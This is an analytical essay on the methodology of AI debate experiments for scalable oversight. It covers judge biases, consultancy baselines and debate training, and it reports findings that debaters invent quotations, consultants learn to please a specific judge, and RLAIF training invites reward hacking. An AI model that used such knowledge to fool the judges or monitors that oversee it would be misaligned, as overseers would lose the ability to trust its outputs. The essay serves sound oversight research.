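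Less prominent filters also applied to the questions. Readers had rated how much of the text each question required, and the average had to be at least 1.5. The answer the question's writer marked as correct had to match the one readers voted for. For the human experiments, the researchers also read every question with its two options and dropped those that no longer made sense, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option. No judge could see two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have taught them something about the second. This left only 200 questions for all the human experiments.

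Such strict filtering limits the results to questions that have one clear answer, take some reading to settle and come from one kind of fiction. It removes questions on which careful readers disagree, though people would want help with such questions outside experiments. Kenton and colleagues reused Khan and colleagues' 400 filtered questions for QuALITY, but their other eight tasks had no comparable filter, so differences between their tasks may partly reflect how much the judge already knew.

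A more direct method is to test the judge. Showing it only the answer options reveals whether they contain clues. Adding the question measures the combined effect of clues and knowledge. Asking the question without options, so that the judge has to produce the answer, comes closest to isolating knowledge. With a model as judge, these tests take a few extra calls per question. With human judges, they require a separate group, because people remember questions they have already answered.

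### Dropping the questions a judge knows

If an experimenter removes the questions that the judge can answer alone, the advantage in the example with a known share of 40% rises from 14 points to 30. Both figures are correct. The larger one measures how much debate helps a judge who does not know the answer, and the smaller one measures the effect of using debate on every question. A developer without an answer key would have to use debate on every question, because they could not tell which ones the judge already gets right.

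Dropping known questions also hides the harm debate can do, because the experiment no longer contains any correct answers for a debate to overturn. The experimenter cannot identify the known questions from a single attempt. Half of all guesses are right, so removing every question the judge answered correctly also removes lucky guesses. The judge's score on the remaining questions would then rise on a second attempt, even without a debate. Repeated attempts help if the judge's guesses vary, but some models give the same guess every time.

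*BenchMarker* (2026) checks for clues more carefully. It shows three strong models the options without the question and uses a majority vote to look for shortcuts, meaning flaws in the options that let a test-taker skip the question. Questions that models could answer from the options alone were much easier for models in the normal format. But questions the tool flagged as having shortcuts were no easier, and if anything slightly harder. Models can therefore succeed without the question through real knowledge as well as through flaws in the options, so an experimenter who drops every question they answer this way will discard sound questions along with faulty ones.

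### New and invented texts

Texts written after a model's training cut-off protect best against memorisation. They take a lot of work to use, since someone has to write questions on each text and other people have to read it in full to confirm the answers, as Pang and colleagues arranged for QuALITY. A text that is new to this year's judge may also be in the training data of next year's, so researchers cannot use the same questions to track progress over several generations of models. And if the new texts are about real events, the judge can still draw on general knowledge, as it could with Carro and colleagues' hand-written claims.

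Invented texts deal with both problems. The logic puzzles in PrOntoQA, for example, are about made-up facts, so knowledge of the real world doesn't help the judge. But such puzzles resemble few of the questions people would want help with. A story written for the experiment by a language model would be more natural, but a judge from the same model family might easily guess its plot.

An easier option is to alter an existing text, for example by changing names, dates or outcomes. A judge that remembers the original will be confidently wrong about the changed facts, and its score without debate may drop below 50%. Debate would then get credit for correcting false beliefs that the experimenters had created. The debaters might also remember the original, and the one defending the altered fact would have to argue against what it remembers.

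### Weaker judges and harder options

Using a weaker model as the judge lowers the share of questions the judge can already answer without requiring new questions, and it resembles the situation debate is meant for. But a weaker judge may also learn less from the arguments and give up correct answers more easily. Carro and colleagues found that all three small open models they tested as judges became less accurate after debates when given no instructions about what to believe. The decline was statistically significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, close to what guessing would give. If its accuracy on the questions it hadn't known stayed at 50%, debate led it to give wrong answers to more than half of the questions it had known.

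Harder wrong options give fewer clues to the answer and make a debater less likely to concede. But an option that is almost correct may make the question ambiguous, so that the judge is marked wrong for a reasonable choice. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* reports that models given only the options scored below chance on some datasets, most of which originally had no options and had them generated later. A judge who starts below 50% because the wrong options are so attractive can gain from debate merely by returning to chance.

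### Reporting results by initial confidence

Experimenters can keep all the questions and report results separately by how confident the judge was before the debate. This shows where debate helps and where it harms. But the judge has to answer first, which might make people more reluctant to change their minds, and each group has less data.

The judge's confidence is useful because a correct first answer can come from either knowledge or luck. In the example where the judge knows 40% of the answers, it gets 70 of every 100 questions right alone, 40 from knowledge and 30 from lucky guesses. Debate then makes it wrong on 4 of the 40 and 6 of the 30. An experimenter who counted all 10 reversals would conclude that debate overturns 14% of what the judge knows (10 of 70), when the true figure is 10% (4 of 40). Looking only at confident answers would remove most of the lucky guesses, provided that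 confidence tracks knowledge.

Judges' confidence does not always show whether they know the answer. Carro and colleagues split their human judges by initial confidence and found that the less confident ones gained about 4 or 5 points more from debate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p > 0.15). If the confident judges had known their answers and the others had been guessing, the model with q = 0.8 and d = 0.1 would predict a difference of 40 points. The gap was probably small because few of the judges knew the answers, however confident they were, since those in the main debate condition started at 41.3% accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it judged transcripts, so researchers would need to check its stated certainty against its accuracy on questions with known answers before using that certainty to sort the results.

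## How position and length biases of judges change the result

A judge with no prior knowledge of the answer may still favour one side for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Position bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of where it appears in the prompt or transcript, and length bias is a tendency to favour the longer argument. Either can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on how the answers and arguments are presented to the judge.

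### What a preference for the first answer does to accuracy

Suppose a judge simply picks the first answer in a share f of its verdicts, and is right at rate q in the rest. Its accuracy depends on where the experimenter puts the correct answer:

- always first: (1 − f)q + f
- always second: (1 − f)q
- first in half the questions: (1 − f)q + f ÷ 2

If f is 0.3 and q is 0.9, these come to 93%, 63% and 78%. Balancing the order removes the undeserved gain in the first case, but it doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the habit. The judge scores 78% instead of 90% because the evidence doesn't affect 30% of its verdicts.

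This loss of accuracy distorts a comparison when f differs between arrangements. In the next example, the judge follows position in 10% of its verdicts when it answers alone and in 30% after a debate. Its other verdicts are right 70% of the time when it answers alone and 80% of the time after a debate.

| Place of the correct answer | Judge alone | After debate | Debate advantage over the judge alone |
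|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 73% | 86% | +13 points |
| Balanced | 68% | 71% | +3 points |
| Always second | 63% | 56% | −7 points |

Debate improves the verdicts that rest on evidence by 10 points in every row. The measured improvement is less than half of that in the balanced design, and larger than 10 points when the correct answer comes first.

The formula overstates the harm from position bias if judges follow position only when they cannot decide. A judge who would otherwise have guessed loses no accuracy by always taking the first answer. Khan and colleagues found partial support for this explanation, since GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average in verdicts that changed when they swapped the order. But in 25% of cases, apparently meaning a quarter of the verdicts that changed, it was more than 98% confident even though it reversed its decision. Either these were not guesses,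 or the model's confidence was a poor sign of when it was guessing.

### Swapping the order or randomising it

Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate twice, once in the original order and once with the sides swapped. The swap moves the answer options and the arguments together, so the debater who was B becomes A and speaks first in each round. To reuse the same transcript, they wrote debater prompts that mentioned neither the letters A and B nor the opponent's name. This measures the total effect of order but cannot show whether a judge prefers the letter A or the argument it reads first.

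These measurements of bias are from 2023 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias in every arrangement. GPT-4-Turbo and people had similar bias, except that people showed more when they answered alone. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, always chose A in a related task. A judge that always chooses A would score 100% if the correct answer always came first, and 50% if it came first half the time. The comparison between people and models used at most 47 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

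Khan and colleagues recommend judging with the answers in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that using both orders made no significant difference to mean accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance. Their judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debate than in the other arrangements, but the average position they chose was the same with one order as with both. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the position of the correct answer is enough.

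A footnote in Kenton and colleagues' paper largely explains the disagreement. Khan and colleagues had told them privately that the earlier study's single-order runs always put the correct answer first. Adding the reverse order to such runs removes the gain from a judge's bias toward the first answer, so accuracy can fall a long way. Kenton and colleagues' single-order runs already placed the correct answer at random, so they had no such gain to remove. Khan and colleagues' main results for model judges use both orders, so the 76% for debate does not include this gain either.

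Randomising and swapping therefore give the same accuracy on average, and the choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each needs. For the judge with f = 0.3 and q = 0.9 and a task of 128 questions, one verdict per question in random order gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, and averaging both orders reduces it to about 2.7. Judging 256 questions once each would do slightly better, at 2.6 points, but a new question requires a new debate, while a swapped transcript requires only another verdict. Swapping therefore gains precision with less computation if the experimenter can reuse the transcript. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order, which takes more computation and means that a changed verdict could also come from different arguments.

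Neither method corrects for a judge that relies on position more in debate than in other conditions. On Kenton and colleagues' shared-information tasks, position bias may have made a real advantage of debate over the judge alone look smaller. In Khan and colleagues' human data, the bias would instead make debate look better if people rely on position more when they answer alone, because it would lower their baseline. This effect is probably small, because people who have not read the story are mostly guessing when they answer alone.

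### Counting only consistent verdicts

With both orders available, an experimenter could keep only the questions on which the judge picks the same answer twice. For the judge with f = 0.3 and q = 0.9, 63% of questions get the right answer both times, 7% get the wrong answer both times, and 30% get a verdict that changes with the order. There are three ways to score this:

- Averaging the two orders gives 78%, because each changed verdict is right once.
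- Dropping the changed verdicts gives 90%, on 70% of the questions.
- Counting the changed verdicts as failures gives 63%.

The average estimates how well the judge would do if it saw each debate once in a random order. Dropping the changed verdicts would recover q, and the full 10-point advantage in the earlier example, only if the dropped questions were no harder than the others, which is unlikely. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency depends on how close the two items being compared are, and is therefore an unreliable measure of how good the judge is. Dropping changed verdicts would thus tend to remove the hardest questions. If verdicts changed more often after debates than when the judge answered alone, it would also remove more questions from the debate condition and make debate look better than it is.

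Consistent verdicts can also come from luck. A judge that guesses independently each time picks the same answer twice on half of the questions. If a judge knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 80%, but its measured accuracy rises to 87.5% when the changed verdicts are dropped. It is safer to use the average over both orders as the main result and to report, for every arrangement, how often the verdict changed with the order.

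Counting inconsistent verdicts as failures penalises a judge twice for a single uncertain question, once for the wrong verdict and once for the right one. The setup with more position bias therefore looks worse than it would in use.

### Position bias in newer judges

More recent measurements show that some judges have almost no position bias, but others still have a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and showed them every pair of responses in both orders. The first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the most capable models had less bias than small, cheap ones.

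A departure of 19.2 points means that Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. In the simple model, f would be at least twice the departure, or about 0.38. At that rate, a judge that was right in 90% of its other verdicts would score only about 75% in a balanced debate experiment. The true share could be higher, since a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others may show no overall preference. The average position that Kenton and colleagues reported can fail to reveal bias for the same reason.

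Judges also differ in which position they prefer. GPT-4-Base always chose the first option, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that three newer judges leaned towards the second when they compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the strongest preference. Of the 908 comparisons in which swapping the summaries changed its verdict, it chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini had a moderate preference for the second summary, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had hardly any. Always putting the correct answer first would therefore raise some judges' scores and lower others'.

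Studies have found that judges often change their verdicts when the two responses swap positions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. Those judges could also declare a tie, which gave them another way to be inconsistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. A debate judge with that rate could score at most about 61% in a balanced design, even if all its consistent verdicts were right.

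These rates probably overstate the problem for most debate experiments. The judges were choosing between responses of similar quality, often with no definite right answer, whereas a closed question has one correct option. But debate transcripts are long, and skilled debaters make both options look plausible, so some bias may remain. Position bias also differs between models, so a study cannot rely on an estimate from another judge.

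Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments in their 2026 study of lay people and newer models. Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest judges, fell to about chance accuracy after debates. Strong position bias may explain this, since a judge that always picks the same position scores 50% in a balanced design, but weak reasoning or misleading arguments could also cause the drop. The share of verdicts that changed with the order would help separate these explanations.

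Collecting more verdicts does not by itself correct for a judge's biases. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, object to running more comparisons on leaderboards to make up for biased judges, and propose a statistical model that estimates the biases and corrects for them. In a debate experiment, ten votes on a transcript in the same order mostly repeat the same position preference. Five votes in each order would at least make that preference visible.

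### The advantage of speaking last

Swapping the debaters' positions in the transcript works only when they write simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before writing each speech, and the first speaker cannot answer the second's final speech. Swapping their speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the only remedy is to run another debate with the speaking order reversed.

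Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found a strong advantage for the second speaker. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would usually win between about 128 and 162 of the 290. The second speaker won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings, all except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

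The second debater's advantage may come from its extra chance to reply, or from the judge preferring whatever it reads last. The second debater may also often have had the side that the judge preferred anyway. The opening debater picked its side after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own views, and it often switched sides to suit that description. The second debater took the side that was left. But the actual judge had no such personality, and on average it chose the same side of a question in 86% of its sequential verdicts, whoever was arguing.

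Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. This is compatible with the 2025 result, which concerns how often the second speaker wins. The 2025 study could not measure accuracy because its questions had no correct answers. Suppose the debater with the correct answer wins 85% of the time when it speaks second and 65% when it speaks first. If it speaks first and second equally often, accuracy is 75%, but the second speaker wins 60% of all debates. If accuracy in simultaneous debates were also 75%, comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the advantage of speaking second.

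An advantage from speaking order would distort accuracy if the correct side spoke second more often than first. In proposer-critic debate, the solution has to come before the criticism, so an order effect would also be hard to separate from the judge's tendency to endorse the proposer. Carro and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using simultaneous turns.

### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues noticed length bias when debaters revised their arguments in response to a critic. The revised arguments were usually much longer and won more often, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge merely preferred longer text.

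They tested this with a tournament of six debaters, in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 were each told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates on 291 questions. They found that debaters with higher word targets earned higher ratings, and take this as evidence that the judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

Longer arguments won more often in the tournament, but this doesn't show that the judge rewards length itself. A debater with 300 words can quote more of the story and answer more objections, and a sensible judge should sometimes find that more convincing. A clearer test would be to add words to an argument without adding evidence or reasoning, and check whether the verdict changes.

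The effect on accuracy depends on which side writes more. Suppose the longer argument decides a share g of verdicts, the judge is right at rate q in the rest, and the correct side has the longer argument in a share s of debates. Then

accuracy = (1 − g)q + gs

With g = 0.3 and q = 0.9, accuracy is 78% when s is 0.5, the same as for balanced position bias. It rises to 81% when s is 0.6 and falls to 75% when s is 0.4. An experimenter can set the order of the answers but cannot swap the lengths of two arguments, so s depends on what the debaters write. Reporting s would show readers whether length helped or hurt the correct side.

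*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias in newer judges by correlating the difference in length with the verdict. As with the tournament, the result is ambiguous because longer responses may also be better. For closed questions, experimenters can partly solve this by using the answer key to compare the judge's accuracy when the correct argument is longer with its accuracy when the correct argument is shorter. If the questions are equally hard, a judge unaffected by length should be about equally accurate in both cases.

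### Equal totals and unequal turns

Khan and colleagues responded by limiting transcripts to 900 words in both debate and assigned consultancy. In each of three rounds, the two debaters could write up to 150 words each, and the one consultant could write up to 300. They asked debaters for 100 words and consultants for 200, and generated extra candidates so they could reject arguments outside the limits. Debaters had to write at least 70 words per turn, so one argument could still be twice as long as its opponent's.

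If the total word counts are equal, debate's advantage over assigned consultancy can't be explained by the judge having more to read. But the consultant can spend 900 words on one answer, while each debater has 450. If longer cases are more persuasive, judges will agree with consultants more often, whether the consultants are right or wrong. Accuracy in consultancy depends on the difference between how often judges agree with correct consultants and how often they agree with wrong ones. The extra words would therefore lower accuracy if they helped wrong consultants more, and raise it if correct consultants used them to quote decisive evidence that a debater had no room for.

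Kenton and colleagues instead set an equal limit of 150 words per turn, which gives the same space to each answer that has an advocate but leaves the total lengths unequal. Debate beat assigned consultancy under both designs, so neither total length nor the length of a single turn is likely to explain the whole advantage.

An experimenter could match both total words and turn length by giving the consultant six turns of 150 words. But the judge could then ask roughly twice as many questions, which changes another part of the procedure. With enough resources, an experimenter could run consultancies at both 150 and 300 words per turn and report debate's advantage over each. If the two figures were close, readers would not have to decide which budget was fairer.

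Khan and colleagues also varied length for human judges. One experiment, with 578 judgments on 32 questions, compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. The next experiment was the first to give consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters, to test whether debate had done better because its transcripts were longer. Debate still did better than consultancy. Human accuracy after debates varied little across these experiments, which suggests that length did not affect it much.

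This does not rule out length bias in people, because both debaters wrote at the same length and a preference for longer arguments would have affected both sides about equally. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.

### Overconfidence, unverified quotations and self-preference

Overconfidence matters when an experimenter scores the judge's stated probabilities or discards uncertain verdicts. It does not affect accuracy, because the judge picks the same answer whether it claims to be 60% or 98% sure. Under Michael and colleagues' log₂(p) rule, without the deduction for extra rounds, a judge that is right 76% of the time averages about −0.80 if it always claims 76% confidence and −1.38 if it always claims 98%. The second score is worse than the −1 it would get by always giving 50%.

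Khan and colleagues found that people were underconfident in debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. In debates that people read without asking questions, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate and covered 65% of the questions being judged. In consultancy, even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were not highly accurate. Discarding uncertain verdicts can therefore widen debate's advantage over consultancy without any change in the arguments.

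Judges may also believe quotations that the checking program could not find in the text. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished transcripts so that one debater's genuine quotations were marked unverified. With their early prompts, GPT-4-Turbo was about equally accurate whichever side's labels they changed, so it was ignoring the labels. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct side's were.

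A judge that ignores the labels has no protection against invented evidence, but following them strictly can also cause errors. If the debater defending the correct answer changes one word of a genuine quotation, a program that searches for exact matches will reject it, and a strict judge may then reject the correct answer. Some of the accuracy that experimenters attribute to debate therefore depends on how the judge's prompt explains the labels.

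Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or by a model from the same family. It gives neither side an advantage when both debaters are copies of one model, as in most measurements of debate accuracy. In assigned consultancy, no second copy offsets it, so a judge from the consultant's family might trust the consultant too much. The judge would then agree more often with both correct and wrong consultants, and its accuracy would fall only if agreement with the wrong ones rose more.

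The direct evidence that judges favor debaters related to their own model comes from tournaments between different models and is weak. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges gave higher ratings to debaters built on their own model. Kenton and colleagues found that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that the judges preferred models from their own family. GPT-3.5 might also be worse at debating than at other tasks. Having a third company's model judge the same transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

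## Whether the gain comes from the opponent or from hearing both sides

Debate differs from assigned consultancy in three ways that could help even a judge with no position or length bias. It gives the judge a case for each answer, it provides two sets of speeches instead of one, and it lets each expert point out the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original argument for debate depends on the third. If a judge did just as well after reading two separate one-sided cases, developers would not need the experts to answer each other.

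### Adding the parts of a debate one at a time

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, introduced two baselines that separate these effects. They used QuALITY's HARD questions and hid the stories from the judge. Their debates had two turns. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech. They compared this with three forms of consultancy:

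- In assigned consultancy, which they call single consultancy, one expert writes two speeches for the answer it was given. The judge cannot ask questions and estimates the probability that this answer is correct.
- In ensembled consultancy, they run assigned consultancy once for each answer and average the judge's two estimates.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together and gives one verdict, but neither expert has seen the other's speeches.

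Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too sceptical by averaging its estimates from two runs, one arguing for each answer. Suppose a trusting judge gives answer A an 85% chance after hearing the case for A, and answer B a 65% chance after hearing the case for B. The judge has accepted both answers, so it is right in only one of the two runs. The second estimate implies a 35% chance for A, so the average for A is (85 + 35) ÷ 2 = 60%, and the combined verdict is A.

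The accuracies below are averages over models saved at different stages of training.

| Arrangement | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for the other answer, judged separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases in front of the judge at once |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and experts trained against an opponent |

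Debate has a 9-point advantage over assigned consultancy, and 7 of those points appear before either expert has seen the other's case. The remaining 2 points are about nine of the 433 test questions. They may not come from the experts' replies to each other, because the debates used a model trained to win debates, while all three forms of consultancy used one trained to win assigned consultancies.

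The judge may partly explain why Arnesen and colleagues found a smaller gap between debate and consultancy than the 22 points Khan and colleagues found with model judges. Before training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make it less trusting. Debate accuracy was nearly the same in the two studies, at 76% and 77%, but consultancy accuracy was 54% in the Khan study and 68% in the Arnesen study. The consultants also differed, so the judge's training may not explain the whole difference.

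### How much two separate cases should help

We can estimate what a judge should gain just from having two cases to compare. Suppose the judge's impression of how convincing a case is varies normally, with a higher average for correct answers. In assigned consultancy, the judge accepts any case that seems convincing enough. With two cases, it picks the more convincing one. If it agrees with a share a of correct consultants and b of wrong ones, its accuracy with both cases should be

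Φ((z(a) − z(b)) ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. For Arnesen and colleagues' 68%, taking a as 68% and b as 32%, this gives 75%, the same as double consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, judges agreed with correct consultants about 88% of the time and with wrong ones 40% of the time. The formula gives 84%, which is what judges scored after a debate. For the human judges who scored 78% with Khan and colleagues' consultants, it gives at least 86%, compared with the 88% they reached with debate.

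None of these predictions accounts for replies, so hearing both sides could explain nearly all of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy in these experiments. However, the predictions might match the results partly by luck. The formula assumes that the two impressions are independent and that reading the cases together changes neither one. Replies could also have helped in some debates and hurt in others.

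The calculation is much less useful for a very trusting judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. With 54% accuracy, the calculation predicts that hearing both cases would give a score of 64% if the agreement rate was 91%, and 76% if it was 95%. That range is too wide to show whether replies contributed to the 76% the judge scored after debates.

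### Easy and hard questions

Arnesen and colleagues also split their results by question difficulty. They had an early version of the debater choose which answer to defend, and counted a question as easy if the debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Arrangement | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
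| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate's advantage over double consultancy is 0.3 percentage points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones, so an opponent may be more useful when the wrong answer is more tempting than the right one. But there were only about 147 hard questions, so 3.7 points is a difference of only five or six questions, and the difference in training could also be responsible.

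### More rounds add little

Varying the number of rounds tests the effect of replies more directly, because debaters in a simultaneous debate can't reply to each other in the first round. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. They suggest that the debater with the wrong answer grows more persuasive as the debate continues. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, because a debater needs the second round to criticise its opponent and the third to defend itself.

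Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of rounds had little effect on their results. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates, and their judge was as accurate with one turn as with two. A one-turn debate contains two speeches, as does a two-turn assigned consultancy, so debate's advantage over assigned consultancy in their experiment does not seem to come from giving the judge more to read.

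In Khan and colleagues' experiment, extra rounds helped consultancy, in which the judge can ask questions between speeches. Consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive as the exchange went on. Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy therefore depends on the number of rounds, and a short exchange favours debate. For a fair comparison, an experimenter could choose the best number of rounds for each arrangement using a separate set of questions.

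Despite these results, replies can still decide individual debates. In the debate about Teena's hike, the deciding point, that Eddie talked about isotopes at dinner, came in the debater's second-round reply. But replies can also make the wrong answer win, and if they do this about as often as they make the right answer win, average accuracy stays the same.

The debaters may also be poor at refutation. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' sample debates, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. One says the family are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and the other says they want to make money. In the second turn, each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who cannot read the story has little way to tell which accusation is fair. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters failed to refute each other or the judge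 failed to benefit from their refutations.

Skilled people might make better use of replies than an 8-billion-parameter model. Michael and colleagues thought their human debates succeeded partly because the debates were long and flexible, but they did not test the same debates without replies. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and found no significant benefit, although their judges could check claims in the passage.

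### Debaters as a search tool

On hidden-text tasks, much of debate's advantage over the judge alone may come from the debaters' quotations. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and least accurately with the arguments alone. The same was true of consultancy.

The debaters in effect search the story for the judge and bring back the relevant passages. This could raise accuracy substantially even if neither debater reasons well about them. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up more of their quotations. Debate improves on the judge alone much less consistently in tasks where the judge has the same information as the debaters, as we would expect if finding evidence is an important part of what debaters do.

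The opponent may still be necessary for this search, because arguing the other side gives it an incentive to find passages that a consultant defending a wrong answer would leave out. A debate limited to quotations keeps this competition and removes only the debaters' prose. An experimenter could test whether competition improves the search by showing the judge passages that one neutral model selected as most relevant to both options. If judges did as well with these passages as they do after a debate, the opponent would be unnecessary.

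Debaters finding evidence for the judge cannot fully explain the gain, because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found gains even when the judge could see the entire problem. In that study, a single critique helped but rebuttals added nothing. The quotation experiment also used a model as the judge, and human judges may need someone to explain why a passage matters. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

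### Training against an opponent

Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent may matter more during training than in a finished debate. A debater that keeps losing because its opponent exposes unsupported claims should learn to stop making them. After enough training, it might make so few that removing the opponent's rebuttals would make little difference to the judge. Experiments that only prompt existing models cannot detect this benefit.

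Arnesen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to test the effect of training. They first trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then had it debate copies of itself. At each of its turns, one copy wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in that copy's answer. They then trained the model to prefer speeches with higher scores, without using the answer key as a reward. They trained the consultants the same way, but without an opponent.

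Training raised the debater's win rate against the other saved versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultant raised the rate at which the judge accepted its answer from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. In terms of the earlier formula, the judge's agreement with correct consultants and with wrong ones rose by about the same amount.

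After training, the debater also quoted 96% more words from the stories than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's drop was barely significant. Of what the consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first. Versions of the debater that won more often with the trained judge also tended to win more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to appeal to the trained judge in particular.

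The one-turn experiment gives the best evidence that training against an opponent matters. With only one turn, the judge reads two independently written speeches in both debate and double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the experimenters trained the models. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

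But neither debater in those debates could reply to the other, even during training, so the benefit must come from competing against a case for the other answer rather than from rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a judge notices unsupported claims more easily when the opposing speech offers evidence, so debaters earn less reward for making them.

This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question. The very small p-value for the 4-point gain also doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training from the start. They report that an earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan, who trained Claude for single-turn debates in 2023, did not significantly increase judge accuracy.

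### Baselines for newer training experiments

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests an opponent that can criticise a particular solution. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems have correct answers but are not multiple-choice, and the main result is the trained model's accuracy in solving them, not the judge's accuracy.

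The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge reads a solution and its verdict is the reward. In debate training, a second copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge decides, and this critic is rewarded more when the judge rejects the solution. A third setup rewards the model for matching the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on performance.

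| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI feedback without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, but that is a gain of only about 2 points. The study estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's best score is truly higher, but says this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses four debate runs and three baseline runs.

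Debate's accuracy also stayed close to its best level as training continued, while the baseline's declined. This could matter more than the 2 points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so some of the stability could come from slower learning. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of problem-solving examples would help test this.

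The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem, with no critic, and rewarding the one it preferred. In a preliminary test, this did worse than ordinary AI feedback. But seeing two solutions is different from hearing both sides, because both solutions may give the same wrong answer and neither points to a flaw in the other. In double consultancy on a closed question, one of the two cases always supports the correct answer.

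In other preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the solver produced results similar to or worse than the baseline's. The researchers conclude that training both together is essential, but they also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training. Gould and colleagues found that a critic raised accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little. The two results may be compatible, since best-of-N can only select among responses a model already produces, while training can teach it new ones.

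Rebuttals in training helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

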